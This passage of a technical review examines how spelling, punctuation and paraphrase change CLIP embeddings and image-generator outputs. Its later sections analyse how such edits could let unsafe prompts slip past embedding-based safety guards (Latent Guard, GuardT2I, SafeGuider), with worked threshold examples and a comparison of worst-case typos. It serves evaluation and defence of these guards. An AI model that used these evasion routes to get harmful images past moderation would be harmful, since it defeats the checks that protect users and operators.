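The paraphrase changes the results more than twice as much as the full stop, but it moves the embedding twenty times as far.

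### Which edits matter most

A regression across encoders and types of edit estimated the baseline instability at 0.568. If the rankings before and after an edit agreed equally well at every depth, about 40 of the top 100 pictures would be replaced, which is a large change for edits meant to preserve the meaning.

Paraphrasing and shortening queries changed the results most. Cutting a query down to its keywords or nouns had a considerable effect, and shuffling words had less effect than cutting them. Lexical edits changed the results least, but even a full stop at the end of a query had some effect, when ideally it would have none.

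FARE2-H14, EVA02-L14 and the multilingual LAION5B were more stable than the other encoders. EVA02-L14 was the most robust to paraphrases, which makes sense for an encoder built from a language model. But it performed badly on keyword-only queries, which could be a problem in an image generator because many people write prompts as strings of keywords.

The order of the classes reversed when Tran and Rossetto calculated brittleness. Changes to punctuation and case scored highest, and paraphrases and shortened queries scored lower because they had moved the embedding further. FARE2-H14 and EVA02-L14 were again the least brittle encoders. LAION5B was among the most brittle despite its low instability.

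Tran and Rossetto also report that most of the models normalise case, so upper-case and lower-case queries get identical rankings. For these models the brittleness is undefined, since both the instability and the distance are 0. The high scores for case probably come from the few encoders whose tokenizers keep capitals.

Trivial edits also score high on brittleness partly because of the formula. Instability can't exceed 1, so in the example above, a paraphrase that moved the embedding by 0.2 could score at most $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, even if it replaced every picture in the results. An edit that moved it by 0.01 could score up to $\ln 60 \approx 4.1$. Once the results have changed about as much as they can, larger movements therefore get lower scores. This doesn't affect the finding that full stops changed the rankings, but it makes the comparison between full stops and paraphrases weaker evidence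 about the encoder than it seems.

### Different results are not always worse results

Instability scores go up with any change in the ranking, even a harmless one. If a collection contains thousands of pictures of dogs on beaches, a typo could replace half of the top 100 with others that fit the query just as well. We can't tell whether an edit does harm without knowing which picture is right.

Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval*, tested this with captioned photos. They altered each caption and checked whether searching with the new wording still found the right photo. Besides CLIP, they tested ALIGN, AltCLIP and GroupViT, which also encode text and pictures separately and compare the vectors. The table gives their results for Flickr30k, a collection of about 32,000 photos. Each number is the sum of the percentages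 of searches in which the right photo ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten, so the maximum is 300.

| Model | Original caption | Synonyms | Typos | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 162.0 | 157.8 | 152.8 | 120.4 |
| AltCLIP | 155.2 | 148.6 | 141.3 | 121.6 |
| CLIP | 108.3 | 101.3 | 88.0 | 69.2 |
| GroupViT | 53.6 | 49.8 | 47.7 | 47.8 |

In one study, synonyms lowered CLIP's score by 6% and typos by 19%. In Tran and Rossetto's experiment, however, synonyms changed the search results much more than typos did. Both findings could be true if a synonym leads the search to other suitable pictures, while a typo more often returns pictures that don't match what the user meant. This is only a plausible explanation, because the studies used different queries and models.

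Typos lowered CLIP's score on COCO by 27%, but that set of results looks unreliable. Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives gave CLIP a lower score (31.2) than shuffling every word (41.2), which is hard to believe.

Test results also conflict on word order. Shuffling a whole caption made results much worse in tests by Hendriksen and colleagues, whereas Tran and Rossetto concluded that CLIP often ignores word order. But Tran and Rossetto shuffled only queries already reduced to keywords or nouns, such as "dog beach", which have little grammar for shuffling to disrupt.

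Typos did less damage in more detailed captions. ALIGN lost 11% of its score on the ordinary COCO captions and 8% on a more detailed version, perhaps because the other words made up for the misspelt one. Typos also did not always move an embedding away from the right pictures. Misspelling "couple" as "coupel" improved the results of one search, while misspelling "motorcycles" made another worse.

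In *PRSM*, Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025) reworded captions such as "A photo of a young female academic" and measured how many of the top 100 pictures stayed the same.

| Change to the caption | Share of the top 100 that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| "an image of" becomes "a picture of" | 89% |
| "an image of" is left out | 79% |
| Synonym for one attribute, such as "young" | 70–74% |
| Synonyms for both attributes | 63% |
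| Paraphrase by a language model | 64% |

Schlegel and colleagues conclude that CLIP handles changes to the opening phrase well. Those changes did affect the results less than paraphrasing did, but leaving out three words that don't describe the picture still replaced about a fifth of the top results.

They also report that the full rankings before and after rewording are almost uncorrelated, with coefficients below 0.04. This is hard to reconcile with the overlaps in the table, because the top-100 lists from two unrelated rankings of a large collection would have almost no pictures in common. The overlaps are more believable than the correlations, which may contain a mistake.

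### Effects on generated pictures

An edit to a prompt could affect generated pictures differently than search results, because a search uses only one of the prompt's vectors. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) found that about half of the generators it covered got lower human ratings for how well their pictures matched the prompt when the prompt contained typos.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, tested newer generators with their TrustGen benchmark. They altered image descriptions with spelling mistakes, emojis, hashtags, spaced-out capitals, rare words, disrupted grammar, passages in another language and irrelevant remarks. These changes imitate the habits and slips of ordinary users, but some, such as the irrelevant remarks, are larger than a surface perturbation.

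The benchmark uses CLIPScore, which here is 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for a picture and its description. The robustness score is

$$\left(1 - \frac{|\text{CLIPScore}_{\text{original}} - \text{CLIPScore}_{\text{perturbed}}|}{\text{CLIPScore}_{\text{original}}}\right) \times 100\%$$

A score of 100% means that the edit made no difference to the match. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round and describes a higher score as greater sensitivity.)

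| Generator | CLIPScore, original | CLIPScore, altered | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolors | 32.62 | 32.18 | 94.77% |
| FLUX-1.1-Pro | 32.05 | 32.00 | 94.73% |
| HunyuanDiT | 33.32 | 33.05 | 94.44% |
| DALL·E 3 | 32.97 | 33.16 | 94.42% |
| CogView-3-Plus | 32.77 | 32.86 | 94.34% |
| SD-3.5-large | 33.44 | 32.58 | 94.03% |
| SD-3.5-large-turbo | 32.56 | 31.87 | 93.48% |
| Playground-v2.5 | 33.64 | 32.27 | 92.98% |

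Judging by the robustness scores, the edits changed the match between image and description by 5 to 7%. But FLUX-1.1-Pro's average CLIPScore fell by only 0.2%, from 32.05 to 32.00, and the averages of DALL·E 3 and CogView-3-Plus rose slightly. Huang and colleagues must have calculated a robustness score for each description and then averaged the scores, so that gains and losses both count as changes, whereas they mostly cancel out in the average CLIPScores.

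Random variation would produce the same pattern, because two pictures made from the same prompt but different starting noise will have somewhat different CLIPScores. Huang and colleagues don't report how much the score varies between two pictures from an unaltered prompt, so it is unclear how much of the 5 to 7% comes from the edits. CLIPScore is also an unreliable measure. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that it can change noticeably when the brightness of a picture's pixels changes by a single step.

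The fall in average CLIPScore is probably a better guide to the harm. The largest fall was 4%, for Playground-v2.5, so by this measure ordinary slips in a prompt have little effect on how well a newer generator follows it. They may still change the picture a great deal, since two very different pictures can match a description equally well.

### Random typos and worst-case typos

All the edits so far were ordinary ones, made by fixed rules, at random or with a language model. Other studies use a search program to find the edits that do the most damage. Their results are much worse, but they measure the worst case rather than the effect of ordinary edits.

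Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, explain the difference. A worst-case test asks whether any small edit changes the output. If one does, the test counts the prompt as not robust. ProTIP instead estimates the probability that a random edit leaves the output as it was:

$$R(x) = \sum_{x'} I(x')\,\Pr(x')$$

Here $x'$ ranges over the altered versions of the prompt $x$, and $\Pr(x')$ is the probability that a random edit produces that version. $I(x')$ is 1 if the pictures stay statistically the same and 0 if they don't. If a prompt has 100 equally likely typos and five of them change the pictures, its robustness is 0.95, although it would fail a worst-case test.

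Zhang and colleagues generate one set of pictures from the original prompt and another from the edited prompt. They then decide whether the edit changed the output by testing whether the second set matches the original text significantly worse than the first. This accounts for the random variation that TrustGen ignores.

ProTIP leaves out edits that move CLIP's embedding beyond a set limit, to exclude typos that change the meaning, as when "a red ball" becomes "a red bell". But the limit also excludes typos that keep the meaning and still move the embedding too far, and those are the ones most likely to cause errors in an embedding guard.

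*Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares random and worst-case typos in prompts for Stable Diffusion. When fewer than half of the words contained a typo, worst-case typos lowered the match between picture and prompt more than twice as fast as random ones. In another test, two or three worst-case character edits per prompt lowered the CLIPScore by 16 to 22%, depending on the prompt collection. Human raters found a clearly worse match in 77 to 84% of cases, excluding prompts where the edit had improved the match.

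Newer generators are also vulnerable to worst-case edits. *MMDT* (2025) tested several generators on prompts that search programs had altered, and the best of them, Flux, drew only 61.6% correctly. DALL·E 3's accuracy fell from 80.8% on ordinary prompts to 58.8% on one of the altered sets. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports similar damage to SDXL's pictures, and a single worst-case character can lower CLIP's accuracy in other tasks. Tran and Rossetto object that the symbols and digits in such edits are unlike anything a real user would type.

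Gao and colleagues also found that the distance an embedding moves doesn't determine how much worse the picture gets. They compared typos chosen to move CLIP's embedding with typos chosen to spoil the picture while moving the embedding as little as possible. In one set of prompts, picture match fell by 0.21 points for each point of text similarity lost with the first kind of typo, and by 0.46 points with the second. A guard that measures only the distance moved would therefore misjudge some edits.

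The results for random or everyday changes are the relevant ones for estimating how often innocent typos will trouble ordinary users. An operator who relied on the worst-case results would greatly overestimate the problem.

### Encoders based on language models

Of the encoders Tran and Rossetto tested, EVA02-L14 most resembles those in newer generators. It is an imperfect substitute because its developers trained the language model to match CLIP's image vectors, whereas many generators use a language model's internal vectors directly.

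Pictures from newer generators provide some indirect evidence. *ContextBias* (2026) examined which people, objects and camera angles typically appear when FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image depict people in particular roles. About 93% of these associations stayed the same when the prompts were paraphrased or set in another place. Camera angles were less stable, at 69% for FLUX.1 and 72% for Qwen-Image.

These figures may somewhat overstate stability, because *ContextBias* counts an association as stable if a statistical test shows no significant difference between the versions of the prompt. With few pictures per version, such a test would miss many real differences. The associations are also broad tendencies, which could stay the same even if each individual picture changed completely.

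The same distance can also matter more in one encoder than in another. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) compared the embeddings of a set of prompts about nudity and found them close together in CLIP but much further apart in T5. A typo that moved a prompt by 0.05 might take it well outside such a group in CLIP but hardly matter in T5. Dividing each distance by the average distance between unrelated prompts, as Tran and Rossetto do, would make the encoders easier to compare.

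## Why the text encoder reacts to spelling, punctuation and phrasing

Tran and Rossetto measured how much changes in wording alter CLIP's search results, but they did not test the causes. They take their explanations from earlier work: CLIP's training doesn't reward attention to sentence structure, its embeddings are oddly arranged, and a single space may not be able to represent everything a caption can mean. They mention the tokenizer only briefly, although its effect is the easiest to check.

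### A typo changes the tokens

CLIP's tokenizer starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. These merges turn "photo" into a single token. In "phto", the tokenizer can join "p" to "h" and "t" to "o", but the list has no merge for "ph" and "to", so the word stays as two tokens.

| Prompt | Tokens between the start and end markers |
|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | a · photo · of · a · dog |
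| a phto of a dog | a · ph · to · of · a · dog |
| a photo of a dog. | a · photo · of · a · dog · . |

The tokenizer splits the misspelling "phto" into "ph" and "to". The second piece is the same token as the word "to", because the tokenizer marks where a word ends but not where it begins. The encoder receives only a learned vector for each token, not the letters, and the vectors for "ph" and "to" have no built-in connection with the one for "photo". Dropping one letter therefore replaces a familiar noun with a fragment and a preposition in the encoder's input.

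Attention then spreads the change. In each layer, a token collects a weighted sum of values from itself and the tokens before it. As an invented one-layer example, suppose the end marker gives "photo" and "dog" a weight of 0.4 each and the other words 0.2 in total, and the values are (0, 5) for "photo", (5, 0) for "dog" and (5, 5) for the rest. The sum is (3, 3). If a typo replaces "photo" with "ph" and "to", which split its weight equally and have the values (5, 0) and (0, 5), the sum becomes (4, 2), at a cosine distance of 0.05 from the original. By the next layer, the typo has also changed the vectors for "of", "a" and "dog", which come after it, so the end marker collects changed values from them too. The extra token also moves every later word along by one position, and CLIP adds a different learned vector at each position.

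Adding a full stop to the end of the prompt has a narrower effect. In CLIP's text encoder, a token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens, so the vectors for all five words stay the same. Only the vectors for the end marker (EOS) and the padding after it can change. A guard such as SafeGuider, which uses only the EOS embedding, still gets a different input.

Some sensitivity to single letters is necessary, because changing one character can turn a word into another. *Robustness in Both Domains* cites an earlier finding that the generator then draws a different object.

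It follows from CLIP's published design that a typo changes the encoder's input, but it is much less clear how much of the measured sensitivity comes from split words. The encoder can learn to undo some splits because captions from the web contain misspellings, and GuardT2I's language model recovered "photo" from the embedding of a prompt with "phto". A useful experiment would compare typos that split a word into two pieces with typos that split it into four. Split words can't explain the effect of paraphrases, which consist of ordinary words and changed search results more than typos did.

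Language models also mostly use subword tokens, so newer generators have the same problem in some form. ByT5, the second encoder in HunyuanImage-2.1, is an exception. It reads text byte by byte, so a missing letter removes one unit from its input and leaves the others unchanged.

### Matching pictures doesn't require steady wording

CLIP's loss never compares captions with each other, so two phrasings of the same meaning get similar vectors only indirectly, because both have to match similar pictures.

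This indirect pull can be weak. CLIP divides each similarity by a temperature of 0.01, which makes small differences count heavily, and its training batches had 32,768 pairs. If a caption is more similar to its own picture than to each of the other 32,767 by 0.15, its loss is

$$\ln\left(1 + 32{,}767\, e^{-0.15/0.01}\right) \approx 0.01$$

so training has almost no reason to move it any further. Two spellings could both reach this point and still have quite different vectors. The CLIPScores in the TrustGen benchmark correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.33 between a picture and its description. Two captions that each have a similarity of 0.33 to the same picture could have a similarity to each other as low as $2 \times 0.33^2 - 1 = -0.78$. Real captions don't lie that far apart, but the loss on a single picture doesn't prevent it.

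Training gives little direct reward for grammar either. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether models can match captions to pictures from a bag of words, meaning the words without their order. They shuffled the words in the captions of two photo collections and counted how often a model still ranked a correct caption first for each picture.

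| Captions | CLIP, COCO | CLIP, Flickr30k | BLIP, COCO | BLIP, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 78.4% | 81.4% | 97.2% |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0% | 69.0% | 71.0% | 91.9% |
| All words shuffled | 34.1% | 58.7% | 69.0% | 90.2% |

CLIP lost a third of its score on COCO and a quarter on Flickr30k. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the losses as marginal for most models, which is fair for BLIP on Flickr30k but not for CLIP. CLIP also chose the original caption over four reordered versions 46% of the time on COCO and 59% on Flickr30k, where chance is 20%. It evidently uses word order somewhat, though much less than a human reader would.

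Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that a model can match most pictures to their captions without learning word order, because a training batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order. They fine-tuned CLIP with reordered captions as wrong answers, along with similar pictures. Its accuracy at telling apart pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" rose from 59% to 80%. Fine-tuning on the same photo collection without these harder examples raised it to only 64%. Because the encoder's architecture stayed the same, this is good evidence that the choice of training examples causes much of the weakness with word order.

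In *A Fistful of Words*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) went further and damaged the training captions. In 90% of about 2.9 million captions, they shuffled the words, removed punctuation and very common words, and kept at most four of the remaining words. The average caption shrank from 10.3 words to 3.2. A model trained on the result correctly classified 30.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, compared with 29.5% for a model trained on the intact captions.

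Tejankar and colleagues started from a text encoder that had already learned from ordinary text, so their result doesn't mean that CLIP could have learned language from word lists. Naming the main object in a picture also requires little grammar. On some other collections, including one of food pictures, the damaged captions gave worse results.

Bag-of-words learning helps explain why the encoder reacts to missing and misspelt words. An encoder that used only a bag of words couldn't use the structure of a sentence to work out what was missing, so it would react strongly to these changes. It would not react to a change in word order. This fits Tran and Rossetto's results on search, where removing words did more harm than shuffling them. Punctuation needs a different explanation. Perhaps full stops are more common in captions from certain kinds of website, and CLIP has learned to associate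 them with the pictures found there. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Most of these tests match text with pictures, which a guard doesn't do. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025), CLIP was given pictures of coloured shapes and scored the right caption higher than one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time. But a linear classifier using the text embedding alone identified which colour belonged to which object almost every time, compared with 12% for guessing. Such a classifier only computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each possible colour.

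The score somewhat overstates how well CLIP represents which colour goes with which object. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained an encoder to recognise colours without linking them to objects, the same kind of classifier still reached 85% on its text embeddings. CLIP's higher score still suggests that its embeddings contain information about sentence structure that mostly goes unused when they are compared with pictures. A rewording that makes no difference to an image search may therefore change the numbers a guard receives.

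### The shape of the embedding space

CLIP's embeddings occupy only a small part of the available space. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measured the embeddings of COCO's photos and captions before CLIP scales them to length 1. The captions form a thin, stretched shell around their average, the photos form another, and neither shell is centred on the origin. The captions' average is 1.03 times as far from the origin as a typical caption is from that average, and for photos the ratio is 0.94.

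These ratios predict how similar two unrelated captions will look. If every vector is the sum of a shared average of length $m$ and an individual part of length $r$, and the individual parts of unrelated captions are roughly at right angles, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + r^2} = \frac{1.03^2}{1.03^2 + 1} = 0.51$$

The same calculation gives 0.47 for photos. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had measured averages of exactly 0.51 and 0.47 on 5,000 captioned photos from COCO. They say the embeddings lie in a narrow cone, which is another way of saying that the shell is off-centre.

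Tran and Rossetto suggest that this arrangement may make CLIP more sensitive, because a small shift could move an embedding across a decision boundary, but the measurements don't establish this. As Levi and Gilboa note, thin shells are typical of data with many dimensions, so thinness alone can't explain why adding a full stop affects CLIP's output.

The off-centre position shrinks the distance caused by a typo along with all other distances, so it does not make the typo more important. Suppose a typo moves the individual part of an embedding by a cosine distance of 0.1, and the shared part is the same length as the individual part. The distance between the full vectors is then 0.05. The distance between unrelated captions also shrinks, from 1 to 0.5, so the typo's distance is still a tenth of that. However, an operator who copied a threshold from an encoder whose embeddings are arranged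 differently would get the wrong results.

Researchers disagree about why CLIP's text and image embeddings are separated. Liang and colleagues found that the centres of its caption and photo embeddings were 0.82 apart after scaling to length 1, a separation they call the modality gap. They attribute it to the random starting values of the two encoders, which put their outputs in different cones, and to a training loss that keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to contrastive training itself, because the gap appeared even in an idealised experiment without the other suspected causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further candidates, including insufficient training and mismatched pairs. The gap itself is well established, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes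 it as still common in models like CLIP.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) argues that the gap makes matches between text and pictures less stable when noise shifts the embeddings. A simplified two-dimensional example shows why. One caption is at (0, 1) and another at (0, −1), and each picture is assigned to the nearer caption, so the boundary is the horizontal axis. Moving the first caption to (0.1, 1) tilts the boundary, which drops by about 0.05 one unit to the right of the captions and by about 0.5 ten units to the right. The further the pictures are from the captions, the more of them can change sides.

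This could explain part of the instability in image search, although the argument concerns noise added to vectors, not typos. The argument doesn't apply to embedding guards, whose decisions don't depend on the distance between captions and pictures. Latent Guard compares text with text, and SafeGuider's classifier never receives a picture's embedding.

Closing the gap may not improve search either. Tran and Rossetto, citing Liang and colleagues, write that reducing it consistently improves performance, but Liang and colleagues report that enlarging it can also help. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, narrowing the gap after training sometimes makes results worse.

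### Whether one space has enough room

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that some of CLIP's failures would remain however well it was trained. They say an ideal embedding space, with cosine similarity as the only measure, should identify the objects in a picture, link each attribute to the right object, represent where things are, and handle negation. They give a proof that a space which meets the first requirement can't fully meet any of the others.

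The argument about attributes goes as follows. A picture of a car and a ball should be similar to both "car" and "ball" and dissimilar to everything else. The best place for its vector is therefore along the sum of the vectors for the two objects. A red car should still be more like other cars than like a ball, so redness can shift the car's vector only a little, and the shift should point towards the text "red". If redness shifts every object in the same way, a picture of a red car and a black ball has a vector in the direction of

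$$(1-\delta)\,[\,i(\text{car}) + i(\text{ball})\,] + p\,t(\text{red}) + q\,t(\text{black})$$

where $i$ and $t$ are the image and text embeddings, $\delta$ is small, and $p$ and $q$ set the size of the shifts. A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum, so the space can't distinguish the two pictures.

Negation leads to a different contradiction. The requirements mean that the vector for "not a dog" must point directly away from the one for "dog". "Not a dog" and "not a cat" are then only as similar as "dog" and "cat", but they should be more similar, since both describe nearly everything.

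The argument about attributes assumes that redness shifts the embeddings of a car and a ball in the same way, and this is its weak point. Kang and colleagues show that the result still holds if the shifts differ randomly, but an encoder could learn systematic differences. CLIP seems to do this to some degree, because the classifiers of Koishigarina and colleagues also recovered the colours of particular objects from image embeddings, with at least 95% accuracy. The proof is better read as a limit on a simple way of combining concepts than as a description of the real CLIP.

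Even if the proof is right, it has almost no bearing on typos. Kang and colleagues assume a perfect encoder that can place any text in the best available position, and they give each concept only one representative text, so their argument doesn't cover alternative spellings. A perfect encoder could put "photo" and "phto" at practically the same point, which would take up less room than keeping them apart. The proof also concerns different meanings that end up with the same vector, which is the opposite of a typo giving one meaning a second vector.

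This limit is more relevant to certain paraphrases. "An empty street" and "a street with no cars" can describe the same picture, but the second mentions cars and depends on how the encoder handles "no". Kang and colleagues point out that search engines using CLIP return yellow coats for "not a yellow coat". Tran and Rossetto go too far when they treat failures under small changes of wording in general as symptoms of this limit.

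### What a guard inherits from a frozen encoder

Training an embedding guard usually leaves the text encoder unchanged. If $f$ is the encoder and $g$ the guard, the guard's score for a prompt $x$ is $g(f(x))$. A typo that changes $f(x)$ changes the guard's input before the guard can correct for it.

A guard's score can stay the same when the embedding changes. Suppose a guard reads an embedding of two numbers and uses only the first. A typo that moves the embedding from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.4) doesn't change the score, but one that moves it to (0.5, 0.1) does. Training a guard to ignore the directions in which spelling and phrasing move an embedding can therefore make it less sensitive to wording than its encoder.

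Latent Guard's large advantage over CLIPScore on synonyms is evidence that this works for phrasing. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single linear layer on CLIP's text embeddings, using swapped captions as wrong answers. This substantially improved the matching of attributes to objects. Similar training with misspelt copies of prompts might reduce a guard's sensitivity to typos, at least for the kinds in the training data. It would take less compute than fine-tuning the encoder and would leave the generator's pictures unchanged.

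Training can also make the problem worse. In Latent Guard's training pairs, a single word can separate the unsafe caption from its safe rewrite, so the layer has to magnify that word's effect. A typo also changes a single word, and the training captions didn't train the layer to give a misspelling less weight than a change of verb. Whether the layer magnifies typos in practice is an open question.

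A layer trained on the encoder's output cannot recover a distinction that the encoder has lost. If a misspelt unsafe prompt has the same embedding as a harmless prompt, the guard will give both the same verdict, and one of those verdicts will be wrong. This is less likely with a guard that reads every token's vector than with one that reads only the EOS embedding, because two prompts with the same EOS embedding can still differ in their other token vectors.

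## When a moved embedding leads a guard to the wrong verdict

A typo in an unsafe prompt does harm only if it causes the guard to pass a prompt it would otherwise have blocked and the generator still draws the forbidden content. The guard makes this error when the typo moves the prompt's embedding across the guard's threshold.

Latent Guard blocks a prompt whose distance $D$ from a forbidden concept is below the threshold $\gamma$. An edit that turns the prompt $x$ into $x'$ therefore causes a harmful miss when

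$$D(x) < \gamma \le D(x')$$

and the picture drawn from $x'$ still shows the forbidden content.

The rate of harmful misses is the share of unsafe prompts that pass the guard, multiplied by the share of those that produce an unsafe picture. Qi and colleagues scored SafeGuider this way in their tests with informed attackers. Most published detection rates reflect only the first share.

### A typo in the murder prompt

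In the invented example for Latent Guard, "a man gets murdered" was at a distance of 0.2 from the concept "murder", and the threshold was 0.3. Suppose the user misspells the last word and the tokenizer splits it into pieces. The guard's trained layer now gives the pieces a combined weight of 0.4, where the whole word had 0.6. The three harmless words get the other 0.6. With the same values as before, the prompt's embedding becomes

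$$0.6 \times (6,1) + 0.4 \times (1,6) = (4, 3)$$

and its distance from "murder", whose embedding is $(0,5)$, becomes

$$1 - \frac{0 \times 4 + 5 \times 3}{5 \times 5} = 0.4$$

The guard passes the prompt. Whether that is a mistake depends on the image network, which has its own learned weights and doesn't use the guard's layer. The network may still recognise the misspelt word and draw a killing, which makes this a harmful miss. It may instead fail to recognise the word from its pieces and draw a man standing in a street, in which case the guard was right to pass the prompt. The guard's score is 0.4 in both cases, so someone has to look at the picture to know which occurred.

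In this example, the cosine distance between the old embedding $(3,4)$ and the new one $(4,3)$ is only 0.04, yet the distance from "murder" rose by 0.2. Cosine distances don't add up like distances on a ruler, because for small angles they grow with the square of the angle. A movement of about 0.012 directly away from "murder" would take the prompt from 0.2 to the threshold. An operator who finds that typos move the guard's embeddings by at most 0.05 therefore can't conclude that a margin of 0.1 is safe.

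Most movements won't point straight away from the concept, though. In a space with more dimensions, a movement of 0.04 at right angles to that direction would raise the embedding's distance from the concept from 0.2 to only 0.23, and the guard would still block the prompt. So the direction in which a typo moves an embedding matters at least as much as how far it moves it, but the studies of CLIP's sensitivity mostly measured how far embeddings moved.

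The second half of the condition depends on chance, because the same prompt gives different pictures from different starting noise. If an edited prompt produces the forbidden content in half its pictures, a user who generates four has a 94% chance of getting it at least once. A miss is therefore harmless only if the content disappears from nearly all the pictures.

### How an edit could get past each design

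A prompt gets past Latent Guard only if it is far enough from every concept on the list. Suppose the list also contains "killing", and the misspelt prompt is at a distance of 0.4 from "murder" but 0.25 from "killing". The guard still blocks it. A list with many near-synonyms therefore gives some protection against typos, but it also causes more false alarms.

GuardT2I is less likely to miss a prompt because of a typo, since it compares the translation with the original prompt, including the typo. Suppose "murdered" is on its word list. If the language model recovers the word from the embedding of the misspelt prompt, the word check blocks the prompt. If the model produces something quite different, the similarity falls and the similarity check probably blocks the prompt. The prompt passes only if the translation loses the listed word but stays similar enough to the original, for example by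 turning "murdered" into "married".

SafeGuider's recogniser has a different weakness, because it uses only the EOS embedding. If a prompt lay close to the recogniser's decision boundary, adding a full stop at the end could change the verdict while barely changing the picture. In principle, a prompt that still produces a harmful image can therefore get past SafeGuider's recogniser more easily than past a guard that uses every token's vector.

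Few unsafe prompts seem to lie that close to SafeGuider's boundary. When attackers searched for prompts that would pass, only 7.34% of their prompts did, and a random typo should succeed less often than a deliberate search. But the search started from one collection of sexual prompts, so the result is weak evidence about violence or other subjects.

AEIOU adds up evidence from all 144 attention heads of CLIP's encoder, so an edit that disturbs a few heads should barely change the total. But misspelling the one word that makes a prompt unsafe could disturb most heads, because they all start from the same tokens.

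### Harmless prompts that get blocked

A typo causes a false alarm when it moves a harmless prompt's embedding across the guard's threshold but the generator would still have drawn a harmless picture. If a user types "gun" for "gnu" in a prompt about African wildlife, the generator will probably draw a gun. In that case, a guard that blocks guns has not raised a false alarm, even though the user wanted an antelope.

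With Latent Guard, the prompts most at risk of a wrong verdict are harmless ones that already lie near a forbidden concept. "A man gets kissed" was at a distance of 0.84 from "murder", so a typo would have to move it a long way to get it blocked. A prompt for a painting of a funeral might be at 0.35 from "corpse", and a typo that moved it to 0.28 would get it blocked. The guard checks each prompt against hundreds of concepts, and a typo only has to bring the prompt too close to one of them.

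GuardT2I is most likely to wrongly block prompts with rare words. It blocked a prompt containing "malayalam" even though the word was spelt correctly, and a typo in such a word gives its language model even less information.

Non-native phrasing could cause a wrong verdict in some cases but not others. If someone writes "old man sit on bench in park", GuardT2I's language model will probably produce a caption with the same meaning, and the similarity between prompt and caption should stay high. Other phrases change the apparent meaning. French and German speakers use "shooting" for a photo session and might ask for "a wedding shooting in the park". The encoder learned mostly from English captions, in which "shooting" often involves a gun. Latent Guard could match the prompt to a violent concept, even though the rest of the sentence leads the generator to draw a bride and groom.

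False alarms of this kind could easily outnumber harmful misses because most prompts are harmless. Suppose 100 prompts in 100,000 are unsafe and one prompt in ten contains a typo. Then 10 unsafe prompts and 9,990 harmless ones contain typos. If the typos get one in ten of those unsafe prompts through and one in a hundred of the harmless ones blocked, the operator has one additional miss and about 100 additional refusals. The rates are invented, but with this share of unsafe prompts, a typo would have to be about a thousand times as likely to change the verdict on an unsafe prompt as on a harmless one for misses to equal false alarms.

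Refusing a harmless prompt does less harm than producing a harmful picture, but the refusals would mainly affect people with dyslexia and people writing in a second language. The cause would also be hard to find, because a user whose harmless prompt is refused has no reason to suspect a spelling mistake.

### Later tests of Latent Guard and GuardT2I

Later papers have tested the two guards less often than their prominence would suggest. *PromptGuard* mentions Latent Guard as related work but includes neither guard among its eight baselines. In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their system with SafeGuider but with neither of the older guards. *InGuard* compared its system with general text classifiers. Two teams that were promoting rival systems did test at least one of the guards. Wang and colleagues tested both alongside their own system, AEIOU, and Qi and colleagues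 tested GuardT2I alongside theirs, SafeGuider.

Wang and colleagues used 25,008 harmless photo captions from COCO and about 10,000 unsafe prompts from ten groups. They chose thresholds on 2,000 training prompts to maximise F1, a score that is high only if a guard catches most unsafe prompts and most of the prompts it blocks are unsafe.

| Measure | Latent Guard | GuardT2I | AEIOU |
|---|---|---|---|
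| Unsafe prompts caught | 50.2% | 71.0% | 98.3% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 14.0% | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| AUROC | 0.758 | 0.916 | 0.999 |
| Unsafe prompts caught when 1% of harmless ones are blocked | 16.9% | 34.9% | 98.4% |

The results in the first two columns are close to what the original papers found on similar prompts, though much worse than those papers' headline results. Latent Guard's AUROC was only 0.749 on I2P++, and GuardT2I's was 0.926 on I2P, its lowest score. Almost half of the unsafe prompts in the new test came from I2P, so the choice of prompts explains much of the apparent decline.

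The last row matters most for a public service, because blocking even 1% of harmless prompts causes a lot of trouble. At that rate, Latent Guard caught one unsafe prompt in six and GuardT2I caught about one in three. Latent Guard's low figure is consistent with the later test by Li and colleagues.

AEIOU had an advantage in this comparison because its 2,000 training prompts came from the same collections as the test prompts. A fairer test would have used collections that were new to all three guards.

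The speeds suggest that the two guards weren't running as their designers intended. Wang and colleagues measured 168 milliseconds per prompt for Latent Guard and 352 for GuardT2I, compared with about 1 and 59 in the original papers. For GuardT2I, both teams used the same type of graphics card. Slowness doesn't make a verdict wrong, but it is a sign that the set-up differed. For example, Latent Guard might have recomputed the concept embeddings for each prompt instead of storing them.

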